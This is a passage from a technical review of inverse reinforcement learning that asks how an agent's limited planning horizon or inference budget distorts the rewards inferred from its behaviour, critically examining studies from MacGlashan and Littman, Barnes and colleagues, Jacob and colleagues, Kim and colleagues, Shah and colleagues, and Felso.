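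Every candidate γ̂ was below the true value of 0.99, so the winning γ̂ was too, in all four tasks and with any amount of data. But policies fitted with the winning γ̂ also made consistently fewer errors over the whole grid than policies fitted with 0.99. Cross-validation did nearly as well as an "oracle" that fitted rewards to all the data and chose γ̂ by checking every state. These comparisons are good evidence that a shorter effective horizon can improve predictions in such tasks and that cross-validation can find one.

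The γ̂ that predicted best changed with the amount of data, which is good evidence that it does not measure the expert's foresight. It was high with very little data, dropped sharply as the data increased, and then gradually rose again. The expert's discount factor was the same throughout, so an analyst who read the best γ̂ as the expert's patience would have reported different levels of patience at different sample sizes.

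The bound predicts only the rise. Xu and colleagues explain the earlier fall by noting that a high γ̂ helps the learner generalise to nearby states it has not seen, which matters most when it has seen very few. This is plausible, but it means a longer horizon can improve generalisation, whereas in the bound it only increases the estimation error.

When the data covered most of the grid, the linear program made few errors even at very low values of γ̂. The program assigns a reward to each square and, at γ̂ = 0, still scores an action by the rewards of the squares it may lead to, so different rewards can produce different policies. If it gives each square a reward equal to that square's long-run value to the expert, a learner that looks one step ahead will follow the expert's route. Maximum-entropy IRL made more errors at short horizons, even with plenty of data. Its reward had to be a weighted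 sum of a few features, so it had less freedom to compensate for a wrong horizon.

Some of the advantage of short horizons may come from how the experiments were set up. The linear program requires the expert's transition probabilities from each state. For states without data, Xu and colleagues set them all to zero, as if the future ended there. At γ̂ = 0.99, this mistake affects the estimated value of every state from which the expert might reach a state without data, while at a low γ̂ it has little effect. That would be the effect Jiang and colleagues described, in which errors in the model do more harm the further ahead one plans.

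In the maximum-entropy version, the researchers generated new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the number of recorded states constant. With 100 recorded states, a 20-step horizon gets five trajectories and a five-step horizon gets 20, each from a random starting point. Shorter horizons therefore had data from more parts of the grid. An analyst with a fixed record of someone's behaviour does not get this wider coverage by choosing a shorter horizon.

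The experiments measured success by how often actions matched the expert's, which doesn't show whether the inferred reward is right. If a γ̂ of 0.5 reproduces the behaviour of an expert whose γ is 0.99, the bias formula adds 0.49 times the expected value of the next state to each action's reward. At γ = 0.99, that value can be up to 100 times R_max, so the added term can be far larger than the true reward. A helper that planned with the inferred reward and a longer horizon would count much of the future reward twice.

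### Rewards that do the planning

Receding-horizon IRL, an earlier method, shows this kind of reward directly. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced it, mainly to save computation. The learner plans h steps ahead, ignores everything after that, takes one step and plans again. At h = 0, the learner has only a preference for certain actions in certain states, which amounts to imitation. As h grows, the method approaches standard IRL.

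They tested it on a 30-by-30 grid with a goal worth 1 and obstacles worth −10. The learner received four optimal routes and then had to navigate from two new starting points, and from a familiar one after the goal had moved. The table gives the number of obstacles the learner hit.

| Steps planned ahead | First new start | Second new start | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never arrived | Never arrived | Never arrived | 0.4 seconds |
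| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 seconds |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 seconds |

A learner that plans six steps ahead cannot plan all the way to a goal 30 steps away. It still reached the goal because the method also let the reward depend on the distance to the nearest square of each colour. The true reward was zero over most of the grid, with abrupt changes at the goal and the obstacles. The reward inferred with h = 6 instead rose smoothly towards the goal and looked more like the expert's value function. The inferred reward therefore included the results of the expert's planning. An analyst who took it literally would conclude that the expert enjoyed each step closer to the goal.

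MacGlashan and Littman also found that the most successful horizon depended on the demonstration. In one task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After one demonstration that included the rocking, the learner with h = 0 escaped fastest, in 107 steps, compared with 139 for h = 4. After a demonstration without the rocking, the learner with h = 0 never escaped, while the one with h = 4 took 141 steps. One of the researchers provided the demonstrations, and the driver's foresight is unlikely to have changed as these results would imply. When the demonstration is poor, the learner has to work out more through its own planning.

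### Ten steps on Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of a finite horizon on human behaviour in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million recorded trips on a worldwide road network with 200 million states. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), has a setting, H, for the number of steps over which it models the traveller as making a soft-optimal choice among all possible routes. After that, it assumes the traveller takes the single best route to the destination.

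Older methods are special cases with particular values of H. The table shows how often each method predicted the whole route exactly in nine test cities when used with the most flexible reward model.

| Method | H | Car routes matched | Two-wheeler routes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP | Best of 2, 10 and 100 | 50.3% | 55.6% |
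| Maximum-entropy IRL | Infinite | 50.1% | 54.9% |

In a separate comparison of horizons, H = 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. An average car trip had about 100 road segments, so this horizon covered about a tenth of the journey. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all routes within some horizon and approximate beyond it. Kim and colleagues cite the result alongside evidence that models with limited computation predict human choices better.

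The result gives little support for a ten-step limit on drivers' foresight, because H controls how many steps of the trip allow for noise and alternative routes, not how far ahead the driver looks. MacGlashan and Littman's learner ignores every reward beyond its horizon, but the modelled driver in RHIP knows the best route all the way to the destination even at H = 0. If a street is fast for three blocks and jammed after that, the RHIP driver takes the jam into account whatever H is.

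The final predictions also don't use H. Barnes and colleagues use it to fit the reward, then predict that the traveller will take the highest-reward route from start to finish. Their test therefore shows that rewards fitted with a finite H work well in a planner that looks all the way ahead.

The differences are also small. RHIP beat the next-best method by 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122 on 360,000 test routes. Neither is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although the researchers consider the p-values conservative because all the methods were tested on the same routes. The choice of reward model mattered far more. With a simple linear reward, RHIP matched only 45.5 per cent of car routes. Maximum-entropy IRL also had numerical problems during training that cannot occur with a finite H. Careful tuning kept these under control,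 but they may account for part of a difference this small. It is fair to say that the finite horizon did at least as well as an infinite one, which is useful to engineers who want to save computing time.

### When the best-fitting horizon is the right one

Predictive accuracy can reveal a planner's horizon if the reward can't adjust much to make up for a wrong one. *RHIP recovers the demonstrator's planning horizon*, from the documentation for the econirl software package, simulates travellers on a network of 25 points. The three parts of their reward are the length of each link, the pleasantness of the next point and that point's distance from the goal. The travellers follow the RHIP model with the horizon H set to 1, 2 or 3.

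The software then fitted their behaviour with several values of H and measured the discrepancy between each resulting policy and the true one. In all three cases, the discrepancy was smallest when H matched the travellers' own. For travellers with H = 2, it was 0.013 at the correct value, 0.018 at H = 3, 0.052 at H = 0 and 0.042 with an infinite horizon.

The documentation describes the reward as held fixed, though the small discrepancy that remains at the correct H suggests that the software re-estimated the three weights each time. Either way, a reward with three weights could not reproduce the effect of a different horizon. The three features were also the right ones, and the travellers planned the way the model assumes. If real travellers also cared about something the analyst had left out, such as avoiding a particular junction, the best-fitting H could shift to compensate.

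## Inferring planning depth together with the reward

Cross-validation picks one horizon for a whole dataset, and that horizon may differ from the agent's own. Some researchers instead treat planning depth as a hidden variable that can change from one choice to the next. They estimate both the agent's reward and how often it uses each depth. This allows more variation than the method of Yao and colleagues, which gives each agent a single unknown discount factor.

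### Short plans on some choices

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.25 faces the usual near prize, worth 1 and one step away, and a far prize four steps away. It sometimes plans only three steps ahead, as Ada does, and sometimes four. Overall, it takes the near prize 78 per cent of the time. The analyst knows everything except what the far prize is worth and how often the agent plans only three steps ahead.

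| Assumed worth of the far prize | Share of choices planned only three steps ahead | Predicted share taking the near prize when both are one step away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0% | 76% |
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 79% | Under 1% |
| 300 | 79% | Under 1% |

Every row fits the 78 per cent. The agent may dislike the far prize and always see it, or like it very much and usually miss it.

The agent's choices when both prizes are one step away narrow this down. Planning depth makes no difference there, because a shorter plan reaches both prizes just as a three-step plan does. Those choices therefore show how much the agent values the prize that was farther away, and its choices at the original distances then show how often it plans too few steps to reach that prize.

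This works only if the exclusion restriction holds, so that the far prize is worth the same at both distances. The analyst must also have the right discount factor. An impatient agent (γ = 0.5) who values the far prize at 3 takes the near prize 78 per cent of the time in the first setting and 2 per cent in the second. A patient agent whose planning often stops short would behave almost the same way. Moving the far prize to two steps away would distinguish the two agents, since a three-step plan still covers it and only the impatient agent would value it less because of the delay.

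### The latent inference budget model

Jacob and colleagues built a general method on this idea. They assume that the agents share a reward r, such as winning at chess, and that each agent draws a new inference budget b before every choice. The method looks for the reward and the budget probabilities that make the recorded choices most likely, using

log-likelihood = Σ log [Σ_b pᵢ(b) π(a|s; r, b)]

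The outer sum runs over all the recorded choices. Inside the brackets, pᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i uses budget b, and π(a|s; r, b) is the probability that an agent with reward r and budget b takes action a in state s. The analyst doesn't have to decide which budget the agent used for a particular choice, because the inner sum averages over all of them.

Computing that sum could require a lot of computation, since the analyst has to run the agent's planner once for every possible budget and repeat those runs whenever the assumed reward changes. Jacob and colleagues avoid separate runs for each budget by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any number of steps and still return an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so one run supplies the choice probabilities for all 20 depths. If every step requires the same amount of computation, this takes 20 steps,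 whereas separate runs would take 210.

They first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The five agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each agent used a rough formula to score the positions it could reach within its budget, and tended to move towards the best one. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves. A model that treated mistakes as noise predicted 20 per cent, and one that gave every agent a budget of 20 predicted 16 per cent.

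The alternatives were easy to beat. The agents could move in four directions, so random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The simulated agents also followed exactly the model that the method fitted, and Jacob and colleagues present the test as a check under ideal conditions.

They attribute all the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, since the budgets were right. Some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random, so even an analyst with the correct rewards would have missed some of their moves. But if the inferred rewards were badly wrong, the method found how far ahead each agent planned without finding its rewards.

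The scoring formula may be part of the reason. It averages the rewards of the exits, weighting an exit worth R at distance d by e^(−dR), so a more valuable exit loses weight faster with distance. With two exits three steps away, worth 1 and 2, the better one gets only about 5 per cent of the weight. An agent using this formula would hardly respond to the better exit until it got close, so its earlier moves would be weak evidence of what that exit was worth.

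### Budgets in conversation and chess

Jacob and colleagues then applied the method to people. In a game with 46,994 recorded rounds, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. If two of the colours are purplish, a speaker who thinks about how the listener will interpret "purple" may say "blue" instead. The budget here was the number of iterations of this reasoning.

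The method inferred that the least successful players never reasoned about the listener in this way and that more successful ones sometimes did. But it predicted the target colour no better than simpler models. With separate budgets for each skill level, it was right 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for a noise model. With separate budgets for each level of difficulty, it was right 82.7 per cent of the time, against 83.5 per cent for the noise model.

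In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examined in a tree search. The method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves when each rating group had its own distribution of budgets. The best existing approach, which varies how far players depart from their first impressions of a position, predicted 43.8 per cent. A network that imitated human moves without search predicted 42.1 per cent.

The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The rise with time is the most reassuring, because people with more time can be expected to search more. The rise with rating is harder to interpret because all the groups shared one function for judging positions, so better judgement could show up as a larger budget. The same difficulty arose in the four-in-a-row game.

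The chess test also doesn't show that the method can separate budgets from rewards in human data. Jacob and colleagues trained the function for judging positions on about 6 million moves, then held it fixed while they estimated budgets from a set of about 75,000. The players' aim, winning, was known from the start. An error in a budget therefore could not distort the inferred reward, and this distortion is the problem the joint model is meant to solve.

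### Failed plans and other drivers

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, infer which of a few possible goals an agent has by modeling it as a planner with a limited search budget. The simulated agent draws a new budget for each search, averaging 38 positions with their main settings. It follows the partial plan it finds and searches again when the plan runs out. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match the agent's actions.

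In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, moves closer to the gem and gets stuck, because it should have collected two other keys first. The observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. A perfect planner with that goal would not have opened the door so early, so a method that assumes good planning could easily infer a different goal from the failure.

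Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten episodes, six of which involved poor or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search model's and at 0.51 with a noise model's. The sample is small, and the experiment shows how people interpret plans rather than how they make them. The task is also easier than most IRL problems, because the observer only has to choose among 3 to 20 goals and the distribution of budgets is fixed in advance.

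Depth can also refer to reasoning about other people. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) models drivers who have to merge. A level-0 driver treats the other car as stationary and considers only the immediate reward. A level-1 driver expects the other to be at level 0, a level-2 driver expects level 1, and so on. From level 1 upwards, the model sets no limit on how far ahead in time a driver plans, so these levels differ only in how deeply drivers reason about each other.

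They inferred each driver's level together with the weights that drivers put on safety, comfort and progress. The model was trained on 30 recorded merges. In 15 new ones, its predictions of who would yield were correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model that put every driver at level 1. The level-1 model also inferred that drivers in both lanes cared mainly about safety and comfort, whereas the model with varying levels inferred that drivers with the right of way cared more about progress and comfort.

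A wrong assumption about how people reason about each other can also change the inferred reward. A driver who slows down may dislike risk or may expect the other car not to give way. Tian and colleagues consider the weights they inferred more plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others, but nobody knows the drivers' true weights. Tian and colleagues also kept each driver's level constant throughout a merge, though they noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete at the start.

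### Depth that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues let planning depth vary from moment to moment in their method, State-Conditional Adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL). They fit a separate model to each person in two stages. In the first, they train one reward function and four policies that share it. Each policy has its own planning depth and its own learned estimate of the value beyond that depth. In the second, they freeze the reward and the policies and train a "router", a small neural network that assigns each policy a weight depending on the current state.

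They tested it on two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot, and the four depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway, with depths of 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's in episodes withheld from training.

| Model | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
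| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL improved on standard adversarial IRL in both tasks, and its simulated pedestrians behaved more like people. With standard adversarial IRL, simulated pedestrians waited 15.5 percentage points less often than real ones, and SC-AIRL reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

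Plain imitation still predicted better, which is unsurprising because it trains directly on people's actions without having to infer a reward that explains them. The highway figures are not very impressive, though, because people kept their lane and speed 79.4 per cent of the time. A rule that always predicted this would have matched plain imitation and beaten SC-AIRL.

Another measure, the negative log-likelihood, is higher when a model gives low probability to what people did, so lower scores are better. On the pedestrian task, SC-AIRL scored 1.58 and standard adversarial IRL scored 15.7. Giving all five actions equal probability would score 1.61, so most of SC-AIRL's advantage on this measure comes from avoiding standard adversarial IRL's very confident mistakes.

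Averaging several policies tends to reduce such mistakes, however the policies differ. In one of the highway runs, standard adversarial IRL reached 62.4 per cent accuracy. Giving the four policies equal weight in every state raised this to 68.8 per cent, and the router added another 3.2 points. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without changing depth between situations. Testing four policies of the same depth, trained from different random starting points, would show how much of that gain depended on differences in depth.

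### What "depth" means in SC-AIRL

A policy with a depth of two in SC-AIRL does not ignore everything after two steps, as Ada would. It learns from how far events depart from its own value estimates. At each step the difference is

δ = r(s,a) + γV_h(s′) − V_h(s)

where V_h is the learned value function for depth h. To judge an action, the policy adds up the next h differences, giving later ones slightly less weight.

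If V_h were exact, every difference after the first would average zero, so adding more of them would change nothing on average, and policies at every depth would learn the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues make this point themselves. Depth determines how much a policy relies on collected rewards and how much on an estimate, so the four policies differ in what they learn on average only because their estimates are imperfect.

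SC-AIRL learns the reward first, giving all four depths equal weight in every state. It then trains the router, which cannot change the reward, so finding that someone usually plans two steps ahead doesn't change the estimate of what that person wants. Kim and colleagues also tried training the router and the reward together, but this matched 72.6 per cent of people's actions in the training episodes, compared with 76.8 per cent when they were trained one after the other.

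SC-AIRL estimates a reward and a pattern of depths from the same behaviour, but unlike the analyst in the two-prize example, it doesn't use the depths to correct the reward.

### Did the reward change?

If ignoring limited foresight badly distorts the inferred reward, SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL should infer different rewards. Kim and colleagues compared the two rewards over all five actions in the situations each person had encountered. The average correlation was about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway task.

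Repeated runs of the same method did not agree much better. On the pedestrian task, two runs of SC-AIRL correlated at about 0.80 and two runs of standard adversarial IRL at about 0.85. On the highway task, the correlations were 0.87 for SC-AIRL and 0.83 for standard adversarial IRL.

One explanation is that the bias was small. If both methods recovered the same reward and differed only by random variation between runs, their rewards should correlate at roughly the geometric mean of the two methods' run-to-run correlations, which is 0.82 for the pedestrian task and 0.85 for the highway task. The highway result fits this explanation. But the pedestrian correlation is lower than predicted, and for 46 of the 52 people, the two methods' rewards matched each other less closely than SC-AIRL's rewards matched from run to run. So the choice of method probably made a small difference in the pedestrian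 task.

Even if the methods differed only slightly, both rewards could be wrong in the same way. Both methods use a discount factor of 0.99 and rely on learned estimates of the distant future. If a pedestrian has a much lower discount factor, then under the bias formula both rewards contain a similar extra term. The accurate value estimates that make the four depths behave alike would also make SC-AIRL behave like a method with unlimited foresight.

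Kim and colleagues also gave both methods the same known rewards for how an episode ended, including a penalty for collisions. This limits how far the two methods can diverge and complicates otherwise good evidence that they separate reward from planning. The researchers sorted moments in the pedestrian task into ten groups by position and how close the cars were. Both inferred rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten groups, although people waited more often than they stepped forward in six. The rewards are therefore not just copies of the behaviour, but some of the caution that the planner adds comes from the collision penalty that the researchers supplied.

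Correlation is also a weak test of whether two sets of rewards agree on the comparisons that matter. Suppose the true rewards are −10 for a collision, 1 for the near prize and 3 for the far one, and an analyst infers −10, 1 and 0.78. The two sets correlate at 0.99 because the collision is much worse than either prize in both, even though the order of the prizes is reversed.

The test can also fail in the other direction, because two rewards that differ by potential shaping can have a low correlation and still lead to the same behaviour. The STARC distance would avoid this problem. Planning with both rewards on a new road layout and checking which plans people prefer would be even more informative.

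The most serious difficulty seems to be that SC-AIRL shares assumptions with the method it replaces. The results are compatible with a small bias, but the two methods are too similar for their agreement to show that limited foresight does little harm. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have found people's true rewards. They describe the inferred reward as a summary of one person's behaviour in one environment.

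### Links to anxiety and impulsivity

If the inferred depth reflects something real about a person, it might be related to data not used to fit the model. Kim and colleagues compared it with questionnaire responses. On the pedestrian task, people whose depth varied less between situations reported more anxiety, with a rank correlation of −0.295 (p = 0.033). The correlation weakened to −0.225 (p = 0.108) after they controlled for people's game scores.

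The link also depended on how long they trained the router. When they ended training as soon as predictions on a validation sample stopped improving, the correlation was −0.08 (p = 0.57), although this router predicted the withheld episodes better. They trained it for longer partly because that made the depth measures more consistent between runs.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They created an artificial version of each participant that used the same mix of depths in every situation, then refitted the router to the simulated behaviour. The correlation with the real participants' anxiety was still −0.24. The original result could therefore reflect which depths anxious people use overall, even if they adapt their depth as much as other people do.

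The highway task produced a stronger link with motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. More impulsive people shifted further towards the deeper policies when a car was close ahead. The correlation was 0.29 (p = 0.048), or 0.42 (p = 0.003) after controlling for the score. On the pedestrian task, more impulsive people shifted further towards the shallower policies near cars, but the correlation was weaker and not significant. Kim and colleagues point out that in both tasks impulsive people shifted in the same direction as the whole group, but further.

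But the highway measure was hard to reproduce. When Kim and colleagues retrained the models on the same data, the new ranking of people by their shift in depth correlated with the old one at only about 0.2. Averaging three runs, as they did, raises the reliability to roughly 0.43. At that reliability, the underlying correlation would have to be at least 0.64 to produce the observed 0.42. Kim and colleagues note that laboratory measures often correlate only weakly with questionnaires, so 0.64 would be surprisingly high. Chance probably made the observed link stronger than the real one.

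Even if the shift is reproducible, it might not reflect a change in foresight. Near cars, the deeper pedestrian policies wait less and step back or sideways more, so the router tends to classify anyone who moves about near traffic as planning further ahead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that noisier choices near vehicles could have the same effect. They suggest testing the measure by changing people's foresight directly, for example with time pressure.

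### The assumed form of the search

All these methods separate depth from reward by assuming how the agent searches. The assumption determines what an agent with a given reward would do at each depth, and the method finds the depth and reward that best fit the observed behavior. If the agent searches in some other way, the best fit can be wrong about the depth, the reward or both.

Suppose an agent always plans three steps ahead but has a rough idea of what lies beyond. It values the far prize at 3 when the prize is within three steps, but at only 1.5 when it is farther away. With γ = 0.99, the agent takes the near prize 14 per cent of the time at the original distances, and almost never when both prizes are one step away. An analyst whose model leaves out such rough estimates can fit both results by concluding that the agent plans all the way to the far prize on 86 per cent of its choices,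 even though it never plans more than three steps ahead. The analyst has the right reward but would wrongly conclude that the agent seldom needs help seeing ahead.

SC-AIRL includes estimates of this kind, but they come from training a network in simulation and may not match what a pedestrian has learned about traffic.

People may also plan to different depths within a single decision. Someone who stops searching a route at a large loss, as volunteers studied by Huys and colleagues tended to do, might look one move ahead along one route and five along another. A model that chooses one depth for each state can only approximate this.

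Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how well the observer identifies goals when it is wrong about how the agents search. In the maze with keys, when its assumptions were correct, the observer identified the goal 73 per cent of the time three-quarters of the way through an episode. This fell to 53 per cent when the agents gave up their searches sooner than it assumed, after about 8 positions on average instead of 38. In a task where agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agents used a cruder rule to judge how close they were to finishing than the observer assumed.

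Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the agents' behaviour, which became more random and would have been harder to interpret under any assumption. A wrong assumption did not always reduce accuracy. When the maze agents judged distances better than the observer assumed, their more direct actions let the observer identify 90 per cent of their goals. With five human players, whose search method was unknown, the observer was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks.

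These results are good, but they come from tasks with only three gems or five words to choose among. An inferred reward function can compensate for a wrong model of the search in far more ways, and an analyst who doesn't know the true reward may not notice. Researchers can instead learn the planner from data, but only from people whose rewards they already know.

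## Using known rewards and observed deliberation

When an experimenter sets the rewards, an agent's choices can show how it plans. Suppose the impatient agent from the two-prize example (γ = 0.5, λ = 0.25) plays a game in which the near prize pays 1 point and the far prize pays 3, at distances of one and two steps. As before, it takes the near prize 27 per cent of the time, which means a gap of 0.25 in favour of the far one. The analyst knows both payoffs, so γ̂ is the only unknown:

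3γ̂² − γ̂ = 0.25

The only positive solution is 0.5. With this value, the analyst can go back to the original choice, where the far prize is four steps away and its worth is unknown, and correctly infer that the prize is worth 3.

This procedure, called calibration, works only if the agent plans the same way in both situations. Suppose the agent concentrates harder when playing for points, so that its discount factor is 0.9 in the game and 0.5 elsewhere. The analyst will then infer that the far prize is worth about 0.90 and rank the two prizes in the wrong order, and the measured discount factor will seem to support that ranking.

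### Learning the whole planner

The analyst in the example has to measure only one number, because they already know that the agent discounts exponentially. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the whole planner. Their network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. It imitates value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly recalculates each square's value from those of its neighbours, but training can change the weights in the calculation. The network is differentiable, meaning one can compute how a small change in any weight or reward would alter its output. The researchers can therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network reproduces an agent's behaviour, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards.

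One method learns the agent's planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, each for a different grid, and then infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The other has no known rewards and assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It trains a network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network's weights and the inferred rewards together to fit the real agent's policies.

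Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of agent, each with and without random noise in its choices, on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Three kinds concerned foresight: one had a short planning depth, and the other two were naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Two more misjudged how often their moves would go wrong, and the last was optimal. To score a method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned.

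Averaged over all twelve agents, the first method earned 89.5 per cent and the second 86.4 per cent. Networks that assumed an optimal agent earned 67.0 per cent and those that assumed a noisy one earned 79.7 per cent, so learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one. For the optimal agent, an exact planner used in place of the network earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. The researchers concluded that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner is much larger than the benefit of learning.

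| Agent | Learned planner, known rewards | Learned planner, assumed near-optimal | Exact planner for an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Short planning depth | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 91.8% | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| Optimal, with noise | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Short planning depth, with noise | 95.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
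| Naive hyperbolic, with noise | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, with noise | 98.8% | 77.0% | 48.0% |

The results support that conclusion only for agents without noise. The exact planner assumes an optimal agent, and it usually did much worse than the learned planners when the agents were noisy. The experiment did not include an exact planner with the right amount of noise and the wrong horizon, which would have been a fairer comparison. The network's own planning horizon may also have been too short. It recalculated the values only ten times, which may not be enough to carry information about a reward across a large grid with walls.

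The last column also shows roughly how much ignoring limited foresight lowers the score. Without noise, treating a hyperbolic discounter as optimal lowered it by about 2 percentage points, and treating an agent with a short planning depth as optimal lowered it by about 11. These losses are small partly because the score is lenient. Shah and colleagues note that a planner can score well by finding the best square and staying there, so the analyst needs to know little about the other squares. An agent with a short planning depth may never head for the best square unless it starts nearby.

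Learning the planner didn't help with that agent when its choices had no noise. The first method earned 81.0 per cent, and a network that assumed optimality earned 82.8. With noise, the first method earned 95.6 per cent. This is probably because a noiseless agent walks to any nearby reward regardless of size, while a noisy one goes to large rewards more reliably than to small ones, so its choices give information about their size. Similarly, calibration can show that Ada did not consider the far prize, but not how much it is worth to her.

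The second method depended on the assumption of near-optimality. When the researchers skipped the initial training on an optimal agent and fitted weights and rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned only about 3 per cent. Yet this version predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves on new grids with the same rewards and different walls, more than any other method. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but predicted only 26 per cent. Exact matches are difficult because grids often have several equally good moves. Still, an analyst who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked one of the worst rewards.

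### Learning what a driver overlooks

More recent work learns a structured model of the planner instead of a general network. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, which tested standard IRL on simulated drivers who overlook ice, also proposes a way to measure what drivers overlook. It models the driver as planning perfectly but with an incomplete list of the objects on the road. Lists are more likely if they are short and lead to good results when used for planning. The driver may also be biased towards noticing or ignoring a type of object, such as ice, cones or parked cars. The method assumes the reward is known and estimates the biases that make the recorded driving most likely. To do this, it averages over the possible lists, much as Jacob and colleagues average over budgets.

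In simulations with 1,000 drivers, the method recovered the biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers consider parked cars despite a bias against doing so. Calibrating foresight could run into the same difficulty. If the test rewards looking ahead heavily, even someone who finds it hard may do it, and the analyst won't see how that person plans when the reward is smaller.

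The researchers also applied the method to ten real traffic scenes with simulated drivers, and found that about 12 minutes of driving was enough. The neural network needed far more data (7,000 policies), whereas this model has only three unknown biases to infer. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers, and it covers only the first half of calibration so far, because they leave inferring biases and rewards together to future work.

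### Watching the search itself

A record of what a person looked at before choosing, which psychologists call process tracing, can show which choices are informative. Suppose the two prizes are in closed boxes that a person can open before deciding. If Ada never opens the far box, her choice of the near prize is no evidence that she dislikes what is in the far one. If Ben opens both and still takes the near prize, his choice is evidence that he prefers it, at least when the other prize is that far away.

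Felso (2024) developed such a method with the psychologist Falk Lieder in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*. Participants guide a spider through a web in three steps, and each location they can move to hides a gain or a loss, with equal probability. The amounts are 2 or 4 points at the first step, 4 or 8 at the second, and 24 or 48 at the third. Before moving, participants can click on locations to reveal what they hide, but they lose 1 point per click.

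The best strategy is to look at the outer locations first. Before any click, every route is worth 0 on average. Clicking on an outer location reveals a gain half the time, averaging 36, and if it reveals a loss, the player can take a different route. The click therefore raises the expected payoff by 18. By the same calculation, a click at the second step adds 3, and one at the first step adds 1.5.

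The model then applies IRL to people's deliberation instead of their moves. It takes the payoffs as given, treats each click as a soft-optimal choice, and infers what clicking costs the person beyond the stated price. A general effort cost is the same for every click, so the outer locations remain the best ones to reveal. A depth cost is three times as large for an outer location as for one at the first step, so it specifically discourages looking ahead. Three further costs cover moving the mouse and searching in an unusual order. An earlier paper on the approach, *Measuring the costs of planning*, suggests that a high cost of considering future outcomes may explain both short-sighted choices and acting without any planning.

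Felso tested the method by making 335 people wait after each click. The wait had a fixed part of 2, 5 or 10 seconds and a part that grew by 0, 2, 5 or 10 seconds with each step into the web. People who faced a larger depth cost clicked less on the outer locations, as intended. The method could tell with 70 per cent accuracy whether a person's imposed depth cost was high or low, where guessing would be right half the time. Felso describes this as reliably recovering the depth cost for around 70 per cent of people. Accuracy for the effort cost was only 51 per cent, though the waits had not changed behaviour as planned. People clicked less when they had to wait, but not noticeably less when the fixed wait was longer.

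All the inferred costs together explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in the imposed depth cost. The method can therefore separate people into rough groups, but it is too imprecise to reliably correct one person's inferred reward.

Clicks, like choices, can be ambiguous. Someone may leave the outer locations closed because looking ahead is hard, or because later rewards matter less to them. When Felso added a discount factor and diminishing returns to money, the model fitted the clicks better by a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. But simulated players using this larger model matched the real players' clicks on outer locations poorly, with a correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.59 for the model with costs alone, so Felso kept the simpler one. Impatience is also doubtful because the spider's journey took seconds and the players received their bonus afterwards, so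 a gain at the third step reached them no later than one at the first. It is harder to rule out that players avoided the outer locations because they were further away on the screen and the mouse had to travel further to reach them.

### Changing foresight but not the reward

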